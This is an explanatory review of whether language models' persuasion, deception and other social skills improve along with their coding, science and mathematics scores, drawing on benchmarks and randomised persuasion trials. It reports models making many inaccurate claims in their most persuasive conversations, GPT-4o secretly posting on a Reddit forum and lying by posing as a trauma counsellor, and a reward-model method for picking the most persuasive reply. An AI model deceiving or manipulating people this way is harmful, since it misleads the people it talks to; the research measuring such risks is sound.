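# Whether social skill and technical skill scale together in language models

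## What it would mean for the two kinds of skill to scale together

Large language models are programs that learn from enormous collections of text to produce answers, arguments and working code. Between 2024 and 2026 they became far better at mathematics, programming and science. Over the same years, researchers began to measure how well these models persuade people, negotiate, infer what others are thinking and deceive. It is less clear whether these social skills improve in step with the technical ones. A company might want a system that can check a proof or help design a drug but is no better than its predecessors at manipulating its users. Developers can build such a system only if they can raise technical skill without also raising social skill.

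### The skills

Social skill is the ability to understand and influence others, and most of the research covers four forms. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or intends by communicating with them. A typical task is to talk a supporter of a $15 minimum wage out of that view in a short chat. Negotiation means reaching an agreement with someone who wants something different, as when a model sells a used car to a buyer whose top price it does not know. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want, know or feel. For example, Anna leaves her keys in a drawer, her brother moves them while she is out, and the model has to predict where she will look. Deception means causing a false belief on purpose, as when a model hides its role in a party game while the other players question it.

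These four may not move together either. Plenty of people read others well and lie badly.

Technical skill is the ability to solve mathematics, coding and science problems with checkable answers. The standard coding example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a fixed test that many models take). According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the model receives a real open-source Python project and a description of a fault in it. The model edits the code, and an automatic system scores the result by running tests, without human judgment. Much of the data on technical skill comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

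Measuring persuasion, by contrast, requires human participants, because the result is a change in their opinions. Researchers have a model try to persuade some of them, then ask everyone the same question. The persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion between the people the model tried to persuade and a control group, usually given in percentage points.

### How developers build a model

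In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer runs a very large collection of text through the model, which predicts the next word or piece of a word at every point. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. The text includes proofs and code, but also quarrels, sales letters, novels and advice columns, so pre-training offers material for both kinds of skill.

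All later training is post-training, which shapes how the model behaves and what it is good at. Developers train the model on examples of good answers. They also have people rate competing answers, and train the model towards the ones people prefer. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, another form of post-training, has grown in importance since 2024. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. This works only when checking is cheap and reliable, as it is for mathematics problems with known answers and code with tests. For persuasion, the nearest equivalent is to survey a person before and after a conversation, which is slow and expensive. Developers can have another model play the listener, but that may reward tricks that would not work on people.

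Reinforcement learning of this kind is central to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The first were o1-preview and o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024.

Researchers usually describe a model's scale by its effective compute, an estimate of the computation that went into pre-training. Scale is a rough guide to ability when training methods are changing. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, little more than a quarter of its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 to GPT-4's 126 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, which summarizes what a model's results on many benchmarks have in common. A study that plots social skill against compute alone will therefore leave out much of what has made recent models better.

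### Three questions that look like one

The claim that social and technical skill scale together can mean at least three things. It can mean that both skills improve from one generation of models to the next, that among models released at about the same time, the technically better ones are also socially better, or that training a model in one skill also improves the other. Any one of these can be true while the others are false.

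A made-up example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose there are four generations of three models each, and the generations average 20, 40, 60 and 80 points on both mathematics and persuasion. In each generation, one model scores 5 points above average in mathematics and 5 below in persuasion, one is average in both, and one scores 5 below in mathematics and 5 above in persuasion. So the oldest three models score 25, 20 and 15 in mathematics and 15, 20 and 25 in persuasion.

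Put all twelve models on one chart and the two skills seem to go hand in hand. The overall mean is 50 on each skill, and both skills have the same spread, so the correlation is

r = Σ(x − 50)(y − 50) / Σ(x − 50)²

where x is a model's mathematics score and y its persuasion score. The gaps between generations add 3 × (30² + 10² + 10² + 30²) = 6,000 to both the top and the bottom of the fraction. The differences within generations add 4 × (25 + 0 + 25) = 200 to the bottom and take 200 off the top. That gives 5,800 / 6,200, or about 0.94. Within every single generation, however, the correlation is −1: the better a model is at mathematics, the worse it is at persuasion.

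If the persuasion scores are reversed inside each generation, so that the model best at mathematics is also the best at persuasion, the correlation over all twelve models rises to 1.00. Going from perfect opposition to perfect agreement within generations therefore changes the pooled correlation by only 0.06, which is too little to detect reliably with real, noisy tests. A shorter time span helps somewhat. With only two neighbouring generations, the pooled correlation under perfect opposition falls to 500 / 700, or about 0.71. A better solution is to subtract each generation's average before computing anything, or to compare only models released within a few months of each other.

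Comparing only models released around the same time leaves few data points, because only a handful of companies release leading models in any given half-year. Those models also tend to have similar scores, so measurement error alone can make a real correlation look weak. A weak correlation among them is therefore poor evidence that the two skills are independent, unless the tests are precise enough to have detected a strong one.

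To find out whether mathematics training itself improves persuasion, a researcher has to train one model only on mathematics and test both skills before and after. Comparing different models isn't enough, because even if the model that was best at mathematics were also the most persuasive in every generation, the reason might be that rich companies hire good people to work on both skills.

These questions are easy to confuse. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on American survey participants and concluded that recent gains in general capability "drive a substantial increase in their political persuasiveness". Their experiments compare finished models from different companies and dates, so they bear on the generational and same-period questions. But saying that capability gains "drive" persuasiveness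 is a claim about the training question, which the experiments leave open.

### Technical scores from 2024 to 2026

Three benchmarks provide a measure of technical skill to compare social skill against. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with doctorates get 65% right, while skilled non-experts get 34% even with web access. SWE-bench Verified is a coding test with 500 bugs to fix. FrontierMath is a set of original research-level mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the most difficult take days. Tier 4 contains the 43 hardest problems, and Tiers 1 to 3 contain the other 295.

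| Benchmark | Best models, June 2024 | Best models, December 2025 | Models released June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science: GPQA Diamond | 54% | 93% | 96.3% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Coding: SWE-bench Verified | 32% | 65% | 97.0% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Mathematics: FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 1% | 41% | 87% (Claude Fable 5) |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Chen and colleagues, who took them from Epoch AI. For 2026, the science score comes from Artificial Analysis, the coding score from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), and the mathematics score from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

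The last two columns are not strictly comparable. Vals AI, an independent tester, runs the coding tasks in its own setup, with a single command-line tool. The best models of November 2025 scored 76.4% in that setup, so the like-for-like gain over the next eight months was about 21 points rather than 32. The mathematics figures come from before and after June 2026, when Epoch AI fixed or removed faulty problems after finding errors in 42% of the set. Both sets of scores would still show a rise after any plausible adjustment. On Tier 4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, The Decoder reported. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, according to The Next Web (2026).

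A test cannot rank the leading models when they all score this high. Vals AI has stopped running SWE-bench Verified on new models for that reason. Epoch AI once estimated that 5 to 10% of the benchmark's tasks contain errors, and now labels it "Flawed". If that estimate is right, a gap between 95% and 97% means very little.

An index built from many benchmarks avoids part of the problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives more weight to the tests that carry the most information. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index has limitations that matter for a comparison with social skill. A highly specialised model can score low despite great ability in its own field. Epoch AI also leaves out tests that rate models by head-to-head contests, as chess ratings do, so a negotiation tournament scored that way would not count.

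These are the index and Vals AI coding scores for models that appear in experiments on social skill. OpenAI makes the GPT models, Anthropic the Claude models, Google the Gemini models and xAI the Grok models. Claude Opus 5 is included to show the level the series had reached by the summer of 2026.

| Model | Release | General capability (index) | Coding (SWE-bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | – |
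| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | – |
| Grok 3 | April 2025 | 139.1 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 137.5 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 142.3 | – |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 | 57.8% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 146.9 | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 143.0 | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 76.4% |
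| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 97.0% |

Which of two models from the same period is technically better depends on the technical test used. In the table, Grok 4 scores four points higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 in general capability, more than the uncertainty in the index, but almost nine percentage points lower in coding. Grok 4 scored 87.0% and GPT-5 84.5% in Epoch AI's own science tests, a gap within the margin of error, while GPT-5 is eleven points ahead in coding. A dissociation is a case in which one skill differs between models, or changes, while another does not, and dissociations evidently occur within technical skill too. A single model that codes well and persuades badly is therefore weak evidence that social skill is separate from technical skill. To show that, the mismatches between social and technical tests would have to be larger, or more regular, than the mismatches among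 technical tests.

Speeds are even harder to compare. When Epoch AI launched its index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks that AI agents could complete, as measured by the evaluator METR. The same progress is linear on the index and exponential in task length. Researchers therefore can't tell from raw numbers whether a rise from 54% to 93% in science is faster than a rise of three percentage points in persuasive effect. Persuasion may also have a ceiling unrelated to the model, since some people will not change their minds for anyone. Researchers can still compare direction, rank order and the timing of any change in pace.

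Timing is a promising way to compare the two kinds of skill, because technical progress changed pace. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024 and noted that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning.

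### Three hypotheses

The simplest account is that both kinds of skill come from one underlying ability. A model that can follow a long argument, track its implications and plan several steps ahead would use the same ability to solve an algebra problem and to persuade a reluctant buyer. If so, social skill should have started improving faster, along with other skills, when reasoning models arrived. Among models released around the same time, the technically better ones should also be socially better, apart from measurement error. Training on mathematics alone should make a model more persuasive. In benchmark data, a single statistical dimension, called a general factor, should account for most of the variation in scores across both social and technical tests. Making a model worse at influencing people should also make it worse at mathematics.

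Alternatively, the skills are separate and developers train them side by side. Companies sell products that people talk to, so they have reason to improve conversation and code at the same time, with different data and often different staff. Both skills would then rise over the generations, as they would if there were one ability. But among models released around the same time, rankings on social tests would follow each company's priorities and have little to do with rankings in mathematics. Training on mathematics would have little effect on how persuasive a model is. Developers could also lower social skill, or keep it low, without much loss of other skills.

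The remaining hypothesis combines the other two. Pre-training would give every large model a general grasp of language, argument and human motives, and post-training would build particular skills on that shared base. A bigger pre-trained model should then be more persuasive than a smaller one even when both receive identical post-training. Among models that all have a strong base, differences in post-training should determine which is most persuasive, so the link between persuasion and technical skill should be strong across a wide range of models but weak among those with similarly strong bases. A few weeks of training on persuasion should improve persuasion a good deal and mathematics hardly at all. Developers could remove the social skill added in post-training with little effort, but pushing social skill below the level that the base supplies would begin to damage other abilities.

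All three hypotheses predict that both skills rise over time, so the most common argument for a single ability, that newer models are better at nearly everything, doesn't distinguish between them. If models released around the same time consistently rank differently on social and technical skill, that is evidence against a single ability. To tell a shared base from wholly separate skills, researchers have to vary pre-training while holding post-training fixed, or measure how far they can reduce social skill before other abilities get worse. Each hypothesis could also fit some skills better than others. For example, theory of mind might depend mostly on pre-training and persuasion mostly on post-training.

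### Ability and willingness

All of these predictions concern ability, meaning how well a model does a task when it tries. Tests record behaviour, which also depends on willingness, meaning whether the model tries when asked, so a model that declines to manipulate someone gets the same score as one that doesn't know how.

Refusals can greatly distort a model's measured persuasiveness. If a model moves opinion by 10 percentage points when it argues a case but refuses in four conversations out of ten, and refusals move nobody, its measured effect is 6 points. A weaker model that moves opinion by 7 points and never refuses would score higher. Dropping the refused conversations does not reliably fix this, because refusals may cluster on certain topics or with certain participants, so the remaining participants may no longer match the control group.

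Developers train models to refuse requests for manipulation and deception but seldom to refuse mathematics problems, so refusals lower only the social scores. If a company is good at mathematics training and strict about manipulation, the two skills will appear separate in its models, even if the ability to manipulate has grown as fast as the ability to calculate. Developers who try to restrain a model by training it to refuse change its willingness to manipulate, but the ability may reappear when a request is worded differently or after a little further training.

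Some studies check for this. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, with 12,988 participants, the chatbot agreed to carry out its persuasion task in 100% of conversations. Open refusals therefore cannot explain why some models in that experiment changed opinions more than others. Differences in effort still might, since a chatbot can accept the task and then put little effort into it.

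## Randomised trials of persuasion on people

A randomised trial measures persuasive effect by assigning participants at random to either the model or a control group. The two groups therefore start with nearly the same average opinions, so any later gap between their averages can be attributed to the model. Participants often rate their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. In many trials, researchers also ask for opinions beforehand so they can adjust for initial differences.

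These trials need a lot of people. If individual answers still vary with a standard deviation of 25 points after that allowance, and 1,000 people talk to each of two models, the standard error of the difference is 25 × √(2/1,000), or about 1.1 points. A trial of that size could easily miss a real gap of 2 points, which is about how much leading models often differ. Automated tests, in which another model plays the listener, avoid the expense, but they don't directly measure changes in human opinion.

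Four trials published between 2024 and 2026 give the most direct evidence on whether language models' persuasiveness has kept up with their technical skill. Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (the government body that tests advanced models), led three of them.

### Model size and single messages

The earliest trial, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), tested whether bigger models write more persuasive messages, with size measured in parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The researchers took 22 openly available models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters and gave them all the same brief training in following instructions, so that differences in that training would not be mistaken for an effect of size. They also included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, then among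 the best commercial models. Each of the 24 models wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American political issues, 720 in total. In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults each gave their opinion on one of the issues, most of them after reading one of these messages.

Messages from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. The effect grew by 1.26 points for each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of the parameter count, so a tenfold increase in parameters adds about 2.9 points and a doubling about 0.9. Returns therefore diminish sharply, since going from 70 to 140 billion parameters adds the same 0.9 points as going from 7 to 14 billion. Neither commercial model was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters.

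The researchers then looked for what the larger models did better. Message length, readability and the use of moral or emotional language did not predict persuasiveness. The only reliable predictor was a task completion score from 0 to 3, with one point each for mostly correct English, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. Models that scored 2 or less had no estimated effect. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, the effect of model size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant.

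Much of the curve therefore came from small models that could not produce a usable argument. A 70-million-parameter model that wanders off the subject persuades poorly because it lacks basic language ability. The two commercial models already had full marks for task completion, and Hackenburg and colleagues inferred that single messages were close to a ceiling in persuasiveness. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a three-item checklist gives an adequate argument and a brilliant one the same score. They also warn that they only observed task completion and did not assign it at random, so something else that comes with size could be responsible.

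### Conversation and scale

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested conversations rather than single messages. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults took part in three experiments covering 19 models and 707 political issues. Each participant exchanged two to ten turns with a model instructed to persuade them, and the average chat lasted seven turns and nine minutes. GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more in a chat than with a 200-word message, and between 36% and 42% of the chat's effect remained a month later.

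The team found that persuasive effect in conversation still rose linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, at least when every model had the same post-training. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore adds twice as much persuasive effect as a tenfold increase, so the right-hand column of the table doubles the published slopes. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals.

| Models compared | Ten times the compute | A hundred times the compute |
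|---|---|---|
| All models | +1.59 points (1.07 to 2.13) | +3.18 points (2.14 to 4.26) |
| Open models with identical post-training | +1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25) | +3.66 points (2.84 to 4.50) |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | +0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85) | +0.64 points (−2.36 to 3.70) |

The last row is compatible with a sizeable gain, no gain, or a loss. Developers keep their post-training methods secret and change them often, which makes any comparison by scale harder to interpret.

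Two versions of GPT-4o show how much those methods can matter. OpenAI released one in August 2024 and the other in March 2025, and both are thought to have used the same amount of pre-training compute. In a direct comparison, the later version was 3.50 points more persuasive. At the pooled slope, the same improvement from pre-training would require 10^(3.50/1.59), or roughly 160, times as much compute.

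The March version of GPT-4o (11.8 points) was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok 3 (9.1), which analysts believe are much larger. Those two models score about nine or ten points higher on Epoch AI's index than the original GPT-4o. The March version may have been more capable than the original, but persuasiveness still seems to have diverged from general capability here.

This is roughly the pattern to expect if pre-training supplies a shared base and post-training builds on it. All else equal, bigger base models persuade better, but among the top models, differences in post-training matter much more than differences in scale. The GPT-4o result doesn't show that persuasion improved alone, because OpenAI may also have improved the model's coding and mathematics in the same seven months.

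### Picking the most persuasive reply

The same team also tried post-training models specifically to persuade. They built a persuasion reward model by training a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations in which they knew the participant's opinion before and after. Given the conversation up to any point, this model predicts how much the participant's opinion will have changed by the end.

In a new conversation, the persuading model drafts at least 12 possible replies at every turn. The reward model scores each draft, and the participant sees only the highest-scoring one. This method selects from replies the persuading model would have written anyway, without changing the model itself.

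Selecting among drafts raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, level with or slightly ahead of the August 2024 GPT-4o. The average gain across this model and the 405-billion-parameter version was 2.32 points. Fine-tuning the models to imitate some 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added 0.26 points, which is within the margin of error. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points from selection, perhaps because their drafts were too alike for the choice to matter much.

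Hackenburg and colleagues interpret the Llama result as a sign that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. However, the small model relied on a fine-tuned GPT-4o to assess every draft and choose among them. It is fairer to say that an 8-billion-parameter model writes strong persuasive replies fairly often but can't identify them itself. The result is still evidence that social and technical skill can be separated, because choosing among replies can make a model much more persuasive without improving its technical skills, such as mathematics.

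### Facts, and how many of them are true

More persuasive conversations tended to contain more fact-checkable claims. The researchers call the number of these claims in a conversation its information density. They used GPT-4o to count the claims and checked a sample of its counts against those of professional fact-checkers.

Each model had received one of eight persuasion strategies at random. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Two techniques that draw on psychology, moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views before arguing), did worse than the instruction only to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The correlation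 between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the strength of the link is very uncertain.

Information about the participant helped surprisingly little, adding 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. The team gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons behind it, and in some conditions also the participant's age, party and other details.

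A search-enabled version of GPT-4o rated 81% of the 466,769 claims as accurate. Accuracy was lower where persuasion was strongest. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Using the reward model to select responses also lowered the open models' accuracy by about two points. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training moved opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Those conversations averaged 22 claims, nearly 30% of which were inaccurate.

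When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive, so falsehood itself does not seem to persuade people. A likelier explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model trying to produce many facts runs short of true ones. If so, models with more factual knowledge could become both more persuasive and more accurate. Among the open models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both.

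### Older and newer models from four companies

All the models in that trial date from before mid-2025. Chen and colleagues, who concluded that gains in general capability drive persuasiveness, tested later models in two surveys of Americans, with 19,145 participants in total. The first, in August 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. The second, in November, used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 again. The models argued about a $15 minimum wage or about cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants.

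The main outcome was the share of people who took the model's side. An effect of 20 points therefore means that 20 more people in every hundred did so, not that agreement rose 20 points on a scale. The table averages the effects on the two issues. The last two columns subtract Grok 4's effect in the same survey, using unrounded figures.

| Developer | August 2025 | November 2025 | Lead over Grok 4, August | Lead over Grok 4, November |
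|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.2 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 18.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | +3.4 | +6.7 |
| Google | 17.5 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 14.4 (Gemini 3) | +1.8 | +3.1 |
| OpenAI | 15.4 (GPT-4.1) | 15.2 (GPT-5) | −0.4 | +3.8 |
| xAI | 15.8 (Grok 4) | 11.4 (Grok 4) | – | – |

In the raw numbers, no newer model beat its predecessor. But Grok 4 was the same model both times and its effect fell by more than four points, so something about the survey had changed. The most likely cause is how the researchers assigned the stances. In August, everyone who discussed immigration heard the case for cheaper tuition, and everyone who discussed the minimum wage heard the case against raising it, whatever they already thought. In November, the model always argued against the view the participant had just expressed. So every November participant started out opposed to the model's position, while the August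 groups could include undecided people, who are easier to persuade.

Measured against Grok 4, all three developers' models improved, by 3.3 points for Anthropic, 1.3 for Google and 4.2 for OpenAI. This comparison is imprecise, and it assumes that the change in design affected every model equally. On the minimum wage alone, where the published estimates are most precise, the gains are 2.8, 1.5 and 4.8 points respectively, each with a standard error of roughly 2.5 points if the estimates are treated as independent. Only OpenAI's gain comes close to statistical significance. Google's pair is also uneven, because one of the two models is from Flash, its line of smaller, faster models.

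Other evidence also suggests that newer models persuade better. In an earlier study by the same group, Claude 3.5 was about as persuasive as a campaign advertisement. In the August survey, the four models together shifted 20.3 people in every hundred on immigration, while a video of a human advocate shifted 13.5. A seven-turn conversation is very different from a video of under a minute, but the earlier study compared the same two formats.

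Grok 4's results fit poorly with the claim that general capability drives persuasiveness. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have the same score on Epoch AI's index, but in November Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive of the four models and Grok 4 the least. Gemini 3 had the highest index score and came third. Across the four models, the correlation between index score and persuasive effect was −0.03. In August, Grok 4 persuaded fewer people than Claude Sonnet 4 and about as many as GPT-4.1, though it scored well above both on the index.

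The result changes with a different technical test. Grok 4 is also the weakest of the November models on SWE-bench Verified, and the correlation between coding score and persuasive effect is 0.61. Four models are far too few to support either number, and the choice of benchmark determines whether persuasion appears to follow technical skill here.

Rankings also depend on the prompt. Half of the conversations used the fact-heavy instructions from Hackenburg and colleagues. GPT-5's effect was 11.0 points with these instructions and 20.4 with a plain request to persuade, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 20.3 with the instructions and 17.4 with the plain request. Each model's result with its better prompt is a closer measure of ability. By that measure, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are about equal, Gemini 3 reaches 15.9 and Grok 4 is still last at 13.7, though its low rank may reflect less effort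 rather than weaker ability.

### Models against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, compared models with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Their experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 British participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all told to argue with facts. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic.

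The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their past conversations. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

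| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect | Lead of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. A further experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6. In the paper's June version, the model raised the average donation by 17.2 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence. When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, months after the conversations, opinions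 had largely returned to where they started, whether the persuader was an AI or a human, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

Hackenburg and colleagues name Claude Opus 4.6 as consistently the best performer, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1, an older model from the same developer. This fits a rise in persuasiveness over time. The headline results pool the models, so they are better for comparing AI with human experts than for measuring progress between generations. The AI's average in this study was about 13 points, against 11.8 for GPT-4o a year earlier, but the issues, the control group and the mix of prompts all differed, and any of these could shift the result by a few points. The two averages are therefore weak evidence that persuasion has barely improved while science and coding scores have risen sharply.

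One condition helps explain the AI's lead. The models normally wrote about 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held some of the models to the debaters' length and speed, the AI's effect dropped by 4.2 points and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims in a conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12. Across group averages for humans and models together, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion. After adjusting for the number of claims, there was no significant difference in persuasion between AIs and humans.

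The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness, though. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to each of the debaters' conversations, an increase of 54%, which implies a rise from roughly 3 claims to between 4 and 5. The coached debaters were then as persuasive as the slowed-down AI, which made 12. Either the debaters chose better facts or they did something that can't be measured by counting facts. The AI's result is also impressive, because it matched some of the best debaters in the world with no advantage in speed or length.

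### Whether volume counts as social skill

If models persuade mainly by supplying many relevant facts very quickly, these trials may not measure social skill, which is the ability to understand and influence others. The models clearly influence people, but the evidence that they do so by understanding them is weaker. Facts about the listener added less than half a point, and techniques built around the listener's values and feelings backfired. A model that was trained on a lot of text, reasons well and writes fast could get most of these results with very little information about the listener.

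Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that most persuasion works by finding an action that really is in someone's interest and showing them why, because this is the easiest way to get them to act. A system that was extremely good at finding such actions would be extremely persuasive without manipulating anyone. If that is right, persuasion depends heavily on knowledge and reasoning, and a developer who improves those will find it hard to keep persuasiveness low.

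Several results point the other way. In the charity experiment, participants rated the model as more empathetic than the professional canvassers. Personal data may have helped only a little because a model learns what it needs from the first few messages. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of their conversations for ten strategies, and found that using sources and numbers was not associated with changes of opinion. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association, and rebutting the participant was associated with smaller changes. These are only correlations, and a model may well suggest a phone call because the person is already being persuaded.

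Part of the effect may come from people's belief that they are talking to an AI, rather than from any skill of the model's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants debated questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed their partner was a person and others believed it was an AI. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine.

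This suggests another explanation for the slowed-down AI's result. Participants rated it 7.5 points more humanlike than the unrestricted version, so they may have resisted it more. The researchers changed length and speed together, which also changed how human the AI seemed, so the 4.2-point drop could have more than one cause. Their own explanation has better support, because participants' ratings fell most for strength of argument and how much they had learned.

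### From paid participants to voters

In the autumn of 2026, people disagreed about whether any of this carries over to ordinary life. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that it does not. Campaigns in that year's American midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7% of them. None of the first five foreign influence operations that OpenAI documented reached a significant audience. Tadepalli thinks persuasion is easier in experiments because participants have agreed to pay attention and mostly don't hold their opinions very strongly.

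These facts conflict with the trials less than they seem to. Suppose that 1.7% of targeted voters reply to a chatbot, and that it moves each of them by 13 points, as in the trial against human experts. The average effect on all the targeted voters is 0.017 × 13, or about 0.2 points, which is too small for an election poll to detect. If we count only the 10 to 20% of repliers who stayed for an hour or more, the effect falls to between 0.02 and 0.04 points. A model could therefore persuade better than any person and still have no detectable effect on election results. The advertising money is even weaker evidence, because the trials found the models' advantage in replying to people, which a generated video can't do.

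In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also treats getting people's attention as the main limit on persuasion. He cites an estimate by Chen and co-authors that persuading one voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. This saving would be useful to a campaign but not transformative.

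*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), a post for the research organisation Forethought, defines persuasion more broadly to include building relationships, holding attention and shaping what a society takes for granted. By that definition, Linch places current systems somewhere between the median person and the median professional, giving more weight to the apparent lack of real-world impact than to the experiments. Linch also notes that a charity test with £1 at stake may be weak evidence about larger gifts.

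But laboratory tests can also understate what models can do. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o on arguments from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Contractors working for OpenAI rated the model's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers from Zurich secretly had it post on the forum, it reached about the 98th percentile of users at changing minds, partly by lying, for example by posing as a trauma counsellor. No ethics board would knowingly approve such deception, so trials with consenting participants leave out methods that a dishonest operator would use.

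In a follow-up, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) argues that AI influence is within the human range today but is reasonably likely to go well beyond it in the near future. The four trials provide little evidence about that forecast, because participants were paid to listen and most conversations ended within 15 minutes. Getting a stranger's attention and earning trust over weeks may be the most social parts of persuasion, and no one has yet measured whether models improve at them as they improve at mathematics.

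## Automated persuasion tests run on the same models

Automated tests replace human participants with another language model, so researchers can compare dozens of models under identical conditions. Researchers can also test fraud and lying, which would be unethical to try on volunteers. But the results apply to people only if the model replacing them reacts as they would.

### Simulated listeners and AI judges

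In some of these tests, a model plays the person being persuaded, and the score depends on what that model says or does. Two games that OpenAI uses, MakeMeSay and MakeMePay, work this way. In other tests, a model rates a persuasive text, often by comparing it with another text.

In MakeMeSay, one model receives a secret codeword, such as "crate", and tries to steer a second model into saying it in ordinary conversation. The first model isn't allowed to say the word first. The second model isn't told about the game until the conversation ends, when it gets the rules and tries to guess the codeword. The first model wins only if the second has said the word and then fails to identify it.

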